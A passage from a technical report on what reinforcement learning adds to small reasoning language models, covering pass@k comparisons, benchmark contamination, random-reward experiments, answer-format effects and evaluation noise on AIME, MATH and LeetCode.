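| Starting model | Start | After RL alone | After distillation from R1 | RL gain as a share of distillation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50.4 | 0% |
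| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.6 | 24.0 | 55.5 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 14.2 | 69.7 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RL on 8,000 problems | 4.5 | 27.2 | 72.6 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek's RL run | 4.5 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 62% |

These shares are approximate because the two teams tested their models separately and set different limits on answer length. The first four rows probably understate what RL can do, since Zeng and colleagues used few training problems and short runs. DeepSeek's much larger run on the 32B model came closest to matching distillation.

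RL directly accounts for less of the gain in models that learn from a teacher first. DeepScaleR used RL to raise the distilled 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8% to 43.1%, so RL supplied about a third of the final score. RL's share is zero in the published recipe for MobileLLM-R1 and unknown for VibeThinker-3B. It is largest in the much bigger R1-Zero, which improved on its base model through RL alone.

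## Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning or bring out what was already there?

In most published experiments with small models, reinforcement learning (RL) made a model reliable at problems that its base model already solved occasionally. RL has also led models to solve problems that they had failed on every earlier attempt, but mostly in artificial tasks or with some help from a teacher model. If RL only brings out abilities that a small model gained from pre-training and distillation, those abilities limit how far more RL can improve it.

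### One attempt against many

A test that allows one attempt per problem can't distinguish a new ability from better reliability. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can roughly do so. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, the model solves problem A on 2% of its attempts and problem B on 1%. RL raises the rate on A to 60%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that B needs, so its rate on B falls to 0%. The table shows the average pass@k over the two problems.

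| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 512 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores 20 times as high as the untrained one. From 48 attempts on, the untrained model is ahead, and at 512 it nearly always solves both problems while the trained model still fails problem B. When the untrained model overtakes the trained one like this, RL has made some existing solutions more likely at the expense of others. If RL had added a new kind of solution, the trained model could stay ahead no matter how many attempts both were allowed.

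### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they mainly tested the models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that Zeng and colleagues had trained with GRPO, using six problem sets ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested two RL-trained programming models and a 7B model that answers mathematical questions about images.

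In all three areas, the RL-trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other models, trained with different RL methods, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also lost their lead.

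The researchers also compared which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from the teacher and that current RL does not.

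Their most controlled experiment gives a milder result, closer to a tie than to a loss for the RL-trained models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1% and the six trained versions solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH, all six scored slightly above the base model's 96.2%. The base model did better only when GRPO training continued.

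| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, the single-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. The model was probably adapting to the 2,000 problems it was repeatedly trained on. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training for too long on too little data.

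### Could the base model be guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random is right once in 1,000 tries on average. Over 1,024 tries, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%. On average it would get 19 of the 30 problems right at least once, as many as the RL-trained 7B model did. Language models don't guess uniformly, so the true effect could be larger or smaller, but a high pass@1,024 on AIME means little unless someone reads the solutions.

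Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems and reached the right answer by correct reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The RL-trained model did so on 23 of 25.

To remove AIME 2024 problems that looked easy to guess, the researchers had the 7B base model answer each one many times without reasoning and dropped any it sometimes got right, which left 18. The curves for the base and RL-trained models still crossed. The researchers then read the solutions to the hardest of these 18 problems. The base model had found correct reasoning for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model for four of six. These checks suggest that most of the base model's rare successes reflected correct reasoning, but the AIME evidence comes from very few problems.

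Even correct reasoning can involve luck. In one base-model solution that the researchers published as correct, the problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model uses the right formula but makes two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, and the formula subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel and the model gets the right answer, 73.

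The curves also crossed on programming problems, which are a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of test cases by luck. However, many of the models in these experiments are from the Qwen2.5 family, whose pre-training data may have included some of the test problems.

### Evidence that RL can add something

The best-known result on the other side is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with RL for much longer than usual and concluded that this expands the range of problems a model can solve. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Hu, Gu and colleagues write that the trained model found solutions the base model did not produce. *ProRL* does not flatly contradict Yue and colleagues, who left open whether RL on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. They saw a hint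 that it might when sampling 32 answers per question in training, instead of 8, slightly raised pass@k at large k.

The arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue provide cleaner evidence. Without a teacher, RL extended what their tiny models could solve, but only to problems longer than those in pre-training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, expanded what ordinary 7B and 8B models could solve by adding a small amount of teaching. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the ones too hard to give GRPO any signal. They chose ten problems the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it did not solve within 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20 problems, ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle twice.

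Combining RL with a little distillation raised pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with the near-tie in the controlled experiment by Yue and colleagues. The improvement doesn't show that RL alone can do the same, but the distillation used only a few dozen worked solutions, compared with the 800,000 that DeepSeek used to distil its small models.

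The partial-credit experiment by Clay and colleagues is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning than it first seems. On a single AIME problem, partial credit for intermediate results raised a 7B model's success rate from 3.9% to 92.2%, whereas a right-or-wrong reward raised it only to 10.2%. But a model that succeeds on 3.9% of its attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 64, so by the pass@k test it could already solve the problem. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the answer, it never solved the problem even with partial credit, although it learned to reach some of the intermediate results. The experiment therefore shows that better rewards help a great deal when successes are rare, but not that they help when successes are absent.

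### Combining old skills

Some researchers have looked for new abilities in combinations of old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could use the skill in new settings.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the effect of RL on their 1.5B model, trained on relabelled arithmetic, depended on the examples used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When the examples included puzzles with two linked parts, RL extended the skill to puzzles with three to five parts. When they included no linked puzzles, RL brought no improvement, although the model could already solve each part separately. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

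Qu offers a way to reconcile the findings. In Qu's account, what RL can do depends on whether the model can carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it does both, RL makes complete solutions more frequent. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, RL can teach the combination only if a complete solution turns up in training. If it can't do one of the steps, it first needs other training.

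To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem used two to four operations, and a program checked every step. Some models learned each operation separately. Others also saw 100 examples that mixed the two. All then had the same 150 steps of GRPO training. The table gives the percentage of 150 new problems solved.

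| Model | Training before RL | 1 attempt, before → after RL | 64 attempts, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Separate operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Separate operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plus 100 mixed examples | 4.6 → 31.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Separate operations | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
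| Gemma-3-1B | Plus 100 mixed examples | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 |

All three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly before RL, yet without mixed examples two of them learned nothing from RL. Google's Gemma model went from no successes in 64 attempts per problem to solving half of the problems. This looks like a new ability, but Qu found in Gemma's training logs that before RL the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on.

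This may also explain why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where Krishnamurthy and colleagues failed, though neither experiment was designed to measure how often a complete solution turned up by chance. The same explanation fits the survey by Hu and colleagues, which concludes that RL extends what a model can do only when earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

Qu's other measure, skill at separate steps, worked less well. Some models had seen 300 mixed examples but had never learned the adding operation separately, and before RL they nearly always failed when asked to do it by itself. RL still raised their single-attempt scores from almost zero to between 17% and 40%, so they could evidently use the operation inside a longer solution. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show whether measuring separate skills helps to predict the effect of RL once researchers know how often complete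 solutions appear.

### What RL changes in the model

One effect of RL on a small model is to fix the format of its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5B Qwen model through 600 steps of GRPO using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger corresponded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and mathematical formatting, and 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

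The researchers then strengthened these features directly in the base model, without RL. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5%. When they accepted correct answers in any format, the base model scored 27.5% and the RL-trained model 30.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Much of the measured gain from this short RL run came from putting answers in a format the marking program could read.

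To test whether RL had let a 1.5B mathematics model solve problems it couldn't solve before, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They sampled 64 answers to each from the base model and found at least one correct answer to all 29. This was an easy test, because the base model already solved these grade-school problems on 23.5% of single attempts on average, and 60% of the time within four. The problems counted as wrong before RL because the model missed them in the one answer it gave when it always chose the most probable token. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that are hard for the model.

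Longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat. Over 2,000 further steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Another comparison suggests that RL improves on a good prompt mainly on harder problems. On GSM8K, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from RL, which raised it to 76.0%. On MATH, which is harder, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, little more than a third of the gain from RL, which raised it to 61.4%.

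Training with random rewards shows even more directly that RL can draw on existing ability. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 100 mathematics questions, rewarding its answers at random, and its mathematics scores could still improve. Because the rewards didn't depend on correctness, training could only reinforce what the model already tended to write. Random rewards therefore help only if a model's usual answers are already good. When the researchers did the same with OLMo 3, another open model, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%.

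In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. The models differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the resulting answers scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

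The RL-trained model began nearly every answer with "Alright". Just forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%. But when the researchers inserted "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how reasoning models pause and check their work, the score fell to 4.5%. In the successful answers they examined, three-quarters of the substituted tokens were ordinary words. The gains depended on which word was substituted and where, and no simple rule reproduced them.

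The same study includes a fresh pass@k comparison, with 512 samples per problem from the base and RL-trained models.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL | Base model with about 4% of tokens from the RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up again, but only at 256 attempts. The combination of the two models did better than the RL-trained model there, probably because it kept more of the base model's variety. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, since the margin of error just includes zero. RL seems to have taught the model useful choices while making its answers more alike, and researchers can partly separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that RL created solutions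 the base model could never have found.

### Is a reliable success a new ability?

Making a rare success reliable counts as better reasoning in the first of the three senses, answering correctly more often. This matters most when nobody can check the answers, because a user who gets 50 different answers, one of them right, can't tell which one it is. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, choosing the most common of 16 answers gave the base model an average score of 16.7% and the RL-trained model 25.8%.

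The gain from RL is smaller when a perfect checker is available. In the same experiment, the base model solved slightly more problems with four attempts than the RL-trained model did with one. The RL-trained model's answers were about twice as long as the base model's. For contest programs with published test cases, running the base model several times can replace much of this RL.

Under the strict pass@k standard, if the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, solving it reliably after training does not count as a new ability. I think that standard is too strict for long tasks. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts, which no pass@k test would detect. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, although it has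 learned no new kind of step. The experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues shows a modest version of this. The copy of their model that knew only the backward method had practised on puzzles of two to five steps. RL raised its score from 39% to 96% on longer puzzles that suit the method.

RL may do little for unfamiliar kinds of task. On puzzles that call for the forward method, which that same copy had never learned, it scored 11.9% before RL and 11.6% after. RL did not teach it the missing method, at least in a run of this length. Developers of small models therefore have a practical reason to care about what happens before RL, as Xu and colleagues did when they chose versions of VibeThinker-3B by pass@k.

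## How much of the gain is an effect of the benchmarks?

Benchmark effects account for much of the improvement reported in 2025 from applying reinforcement learning (RL) to small Qwen models, and in a few cases for nearly all of it. They explain less of what the best small models can do now, because those models also solve contest problems that appeared long after their base models. A model can score higher because its training data contained the test problems, or because it has learned to put its answer where the grading program checks for it. On an exam with 30 questions, it can also score higher by luck.

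### Problems the model had already seen

Researchers can check whether a model has memorised a test problem by showing it the beginning and seeing whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to several sets of mathematics problems. One problem from MATH begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question with "2^24 a perfect nth power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, made up a different question about divisors.

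The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the remaining 40% word for word. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH that most of these studies use.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
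| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in 2024, so they could not have been pre-trained on the last two sets. When given only 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of the LiveMathBench problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.4% and 1.0% respectively on the same two tests, about what guessing would produce.

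These results make Qwen2.5's scores on MATH and AIME 2024 unreliable as measures of reasoning. They don't necessarily discredit its gains from RL, because a memorised answer can raise the score both before and after training. Memorisation inflates the gain only if training makes the model better at recalling answers it had already memorised.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests, usually within hours or days of the problems appearing. To look for contamination, it also compares models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same contest, using students' results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matches the top 10% of students one year should roughly match the top 10% the next. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was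 much smaller on HMMT, a less widely known student contest that is probably less common in training data.

Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and one problem on HMMT 2025, were similar to problems already online. They judged that these were mostly easy and did not change the overall results. They also found that contamination had inflated scores on AIME 2024, but reasoning models that did well on older contests also did well on newer ones, so contamination did not explain all of their ability.

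K2-Think is a small (32B) reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates whose developers compared it with much larger systems. In *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which runs MathArena, argued that some of the problems used to test the model were in its training data and that the comparisons with rival models were unfair.

Contamination can also enter after pre-training. The pre-training data for VibeThinker-1.5B's base model could not have included AIME 2025, but Sina Weibo assembled the post-training data later. For the 3B model, Xu and colleagues discarded training examples that shared sequences of words with the test sets. This filter catches copies but can miss reworded test problems. The training data contains a lot of reworded material, so it could include such a problem, though nothing in the published results shows that it does.

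### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a Qwen model's score with random rewards before Clay and colleagues did. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual check with a series of worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
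| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the prescribed box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which serve as a control, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, so about eight points depended on rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random ones 10.2. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have memorised, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other reward schemes changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

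Part of the explanation is GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move before the token stops affecting the parameters. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues show that clipping favours things the model already does with high probability. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that had a probability of 0.85 when the model wrote it. If ε is 0.2, the clipping limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Answers that win the coin toss push the token's probability up and answers that lose push it down, about equally often. If the probability happens to fall below 0.68, the losing answers stop pushing it down while the winning ones still push it up. The opposite would happen above 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the token's probability rises on average. A token that starts at 0.50 can reach both of its limits, 0.40 and 0.60, so it has no such advantage.

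Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although nothing runs the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training with random or wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

This habit explains only part of the gain. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the MATH-500 score from 49.4% to 70.8%. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code to 90% would have lifted the score to only 57.6%, and raising it to 100% would have lifted it to only 60.9%.

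Wu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to memory. They argue that the model had memorized many of the answers but did not give them in the expected format, so any RL that taught it the format brought out those answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Each combines random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes in a calculation of up to 20 steps. The exact answers are long decimals, so they gave partial credit for close answers. For example, if the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75.

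They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, and the model eventually did better than its best result in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding the worst answers made the scores collapse.

The experiment shows that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it can't separate memory from ordinary skill, because long calculations differ from MATH problems in more than their novelty. Wu and colleagues note that a typical token in a ten-step calculation has a probability of about 0.5, so clipping gives it no advantage. Random rewards could fail on these problems because the model has no reliable patterns for them to strengthen.

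Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found more direct evidence of memory inside the network. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong rewards, it got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 got worse at both. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 of the Qwen model, and could raise or lower its performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular units there. But they classed a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. This can also happen for other reasons, such as better formatting, so their method probably overstates the role of memory.

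Other models gave mixed results. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, the scores of OLMo-2 and Llama models stayed about the same or fell with random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because its training problems came from sources Alibaba does not list for Qwen2.5-Math. That argument does not address the main concern, because the evidence of memorisation is about the test problems.

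*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that only Qwen models respond to random rewards. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts in which meaningless tokens replaced the question. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The gain could not have come from the training questions, since the prompts contained none. The model could apparently already do the task, and the training made it do so more often.

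Given these results, measuring what RL contributes to a small model requires training the same model with random rewards for comparison. Without that comparison, a gain on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 means little.

### The starting score

A gain can also look large because the starting score was too low. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-7B began at 4.8% on MATH-500. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings for each model and measured a starting score of 64.6%. RL raised the score to about 76% in the first study and 78% in the second, so the final scores nearly agree, but the gain is 71 points in the first and 13 in the second.

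The prompt can make much of this difference. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team's follow-up to its experiments with random rewards, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt. That is almost as much as the model gained from RL with random rewards, and it required no training.

A low starting score also affects the earlier estimate of what RL adds. Zeng and colleagues reported that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the model, it scored 20.7% before RL and 22.7% after, a gain of two points. The gain was still 13 points on MATH-500 and 10 on OlympiadBench. RL helped this model, but on AIME it closed much less of the gap to distillation than the original scores suggest.

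*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of the gain from RL comes from formatting alone. Lyu tested four 7B models, before and after RL on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Asked about someone's average speed, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The RL-trained version put the letter B in a box. A marking program that looks only inside a box counts only the second answer.

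The RL-trained models gained an average of 22.5 points when programs from public code marked their answers. When Lyu marked the same answers with a program that reads both answer formats, the gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported improvement came from formatting. The share was 77% when language models read the answers independently. It was 79% even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

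Formatting added almost nothing on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the base models already put about 96% of their readable answers in a box. It also added almost nothing for a 32B model trained with a different recipe. Lyu's result is therefore strong evidence against claims that RL on mathematics improves a small model's general knowledge or reasoning in other fields, but much weaker evidence against gains in mathematics.

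Marking programs also make errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, the way a program extracts the final answer can change a MATH score by up to 10 points. In one study they cite, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Xu and colleagues used both a program and a language-model judge to mark VibeThinker-3B's answers. The judge may have corrected unfair rejections or let some wrong answers through.

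### Noise on a 30-question exam

Each of AIME's 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers each question once and has an average success rate p, the standard error of its score, which measures how far the score typically strays by chance, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of questions. At 90%, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 5.5 points. A 95% range extends about 11 points on either side of the score, so two models that score 85% and 95% on a single run may be equally good. Longer tests are more precise.

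| Test | Questions | Value of one question (points) | Standard error at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Four answer-only contests on MathArena, 2025 | 130 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Running the exam many times reduces this error only by averaging out the luck of individual attempts. The model still faces the same 30 questions, and next year's might suit it better or worse. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 attempts per question, so VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% on AIME 2026 precisely measures its performance on that exam. As an estimate of its performance on similar exams, the score could still have a standard error of up to four points.

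Hochlehnert and colleagues measured these effects on nine small models. Scores varied between repeated runs by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on the 2023 AMC. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs for small tests.

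They then retested DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and the versions that other teams, including Dang and Ngo, had trained further with RL, using ten runs for AIME and three for OlympiadBench.

| Model | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, retest | AIME 2025, retest | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, no further RL | 28.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
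| Open-RS1 | 30.0 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 30.3 | – | 55.5 |

Open-RS3's lead on AIME 2024 disappeared on retesting, as did the nine-point gain on the much larger OlympiadBench. The trained models scored about the same as before, but the original comparison had given the starting model too low a score, an error that a larger test does not prevent.

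DeepScaleR's gain held up better. The model scored 8.3 points higher than the distilled model on AIME 2024 and 8.0 points higher on AIME 2025, so memory of the older exam can't explain the improvement. By these figures, though, RL accounts for a little over a fifth of its AIME 2024 score, compared with a third by the published figures.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that RL-trained models tend to overfit to older tests, and some of their results strongly support this. LIMR and Oat-Zero, two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and almost nothing on AIME 2025. But Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained from the general Qwen2.5-7B without a teacher, gained 16.4 points on AIME 2024 and 15.7 on AIME 2025. RL without a teacher can therefore produce gains that carry over to a new exam, though many published recipes did not produce such gains.

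### Changing the numbers

Another way to test for memorisation is to alter a known problem so that the memorised answer is wrong. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) made this method well known by turning GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers can be changed. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) summarise the GSM-Symbolic finding as evidence that models relied on superficial patterns, because they could fail on altered versions of problems they had solved.

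Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, applied the method to harder problems and more than 30 models. They wrote 115 small programs, each based on a MATH problem, that generate new numbers and compute the new answer. For example, one problem gives two sides of a right triangle and asks for the cosine of an angle, and the program changes the lengths of the sides. They made five new versions of each problem and tried to keep them as hard as the original.

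| Model | Original problems | New numbers | Problems with all five versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 91.3% | 83.8% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (chat version) | 87.8% | 72.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat version) | 81.7% | 71.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (chat version) | 82.6% | 67.7% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (chat version) | 50.4% | 36.7% | 15.7% |

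The 3B models lost about 14 or 15 points when the numbers in the problems changed, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek-R1. The clearest sign of familiarity with the test is in the results of the two 7B Qwen models. The mathematics version leads the general one by six points on the original problems but by only one point on the altered ones, so most of its apparent advantage on MATH depended on the original numbers.

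Despite these losses, Qwen2.5-3B solved two-thirds of the altered problems, which it could not have done by reciting memorised answers. Some of the loss may come from the marking, which required an exact match with the expected text. However, Balunovic and colleagues argue that altering problems doesn't remove contamination completely, because the same line of reasoning still works. A model that has memorised the method for the triangle problem can use it with any side lengths.

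Most of the small models in this test came from 2024 and were not trained for long reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview is the exception, and it lost 7.5 points, the same as DeepSeek-R1. This suggests small reasoning models may handle changed numbers better than ordinary small models, but one 32B model is weak evidence about a 3B one.

*Fragile Thoughts* tested whether a model detects a mistake in its working. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models a GSM8K question and the first steps of a solution, one of which contained an error such as "9 * 4 = 15", and had them finish the solution. Accuracy fell by 50 to 60% in the smallest models (about 3 to 8 billion parameters) and much less in large ones. Redundant steps lowered accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the small models.

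The result fits the idea that small models continue a pattern without checking it, but the test is artificial. A model may treat a finished line as given, and the test used only 100 problems for each type of error. The small models also lacked the kind of intensive reasoning training that VibeThinker-3B received. It is not known whether such training fixes the weakness. The answer matters for models that are supposed to catch their own errors during long calculations.

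### New problems on LeetCode

The best evidence that VibeThinker-3B's ability is real comes from the LeetCode contests. Xu and colleagues used eight of them, which ended on 31 May 2026, with four problems in each. The model wrote four independent Python programs for each problem, and LeetCode accepted 123 of the 128 after running them against hidden tests.

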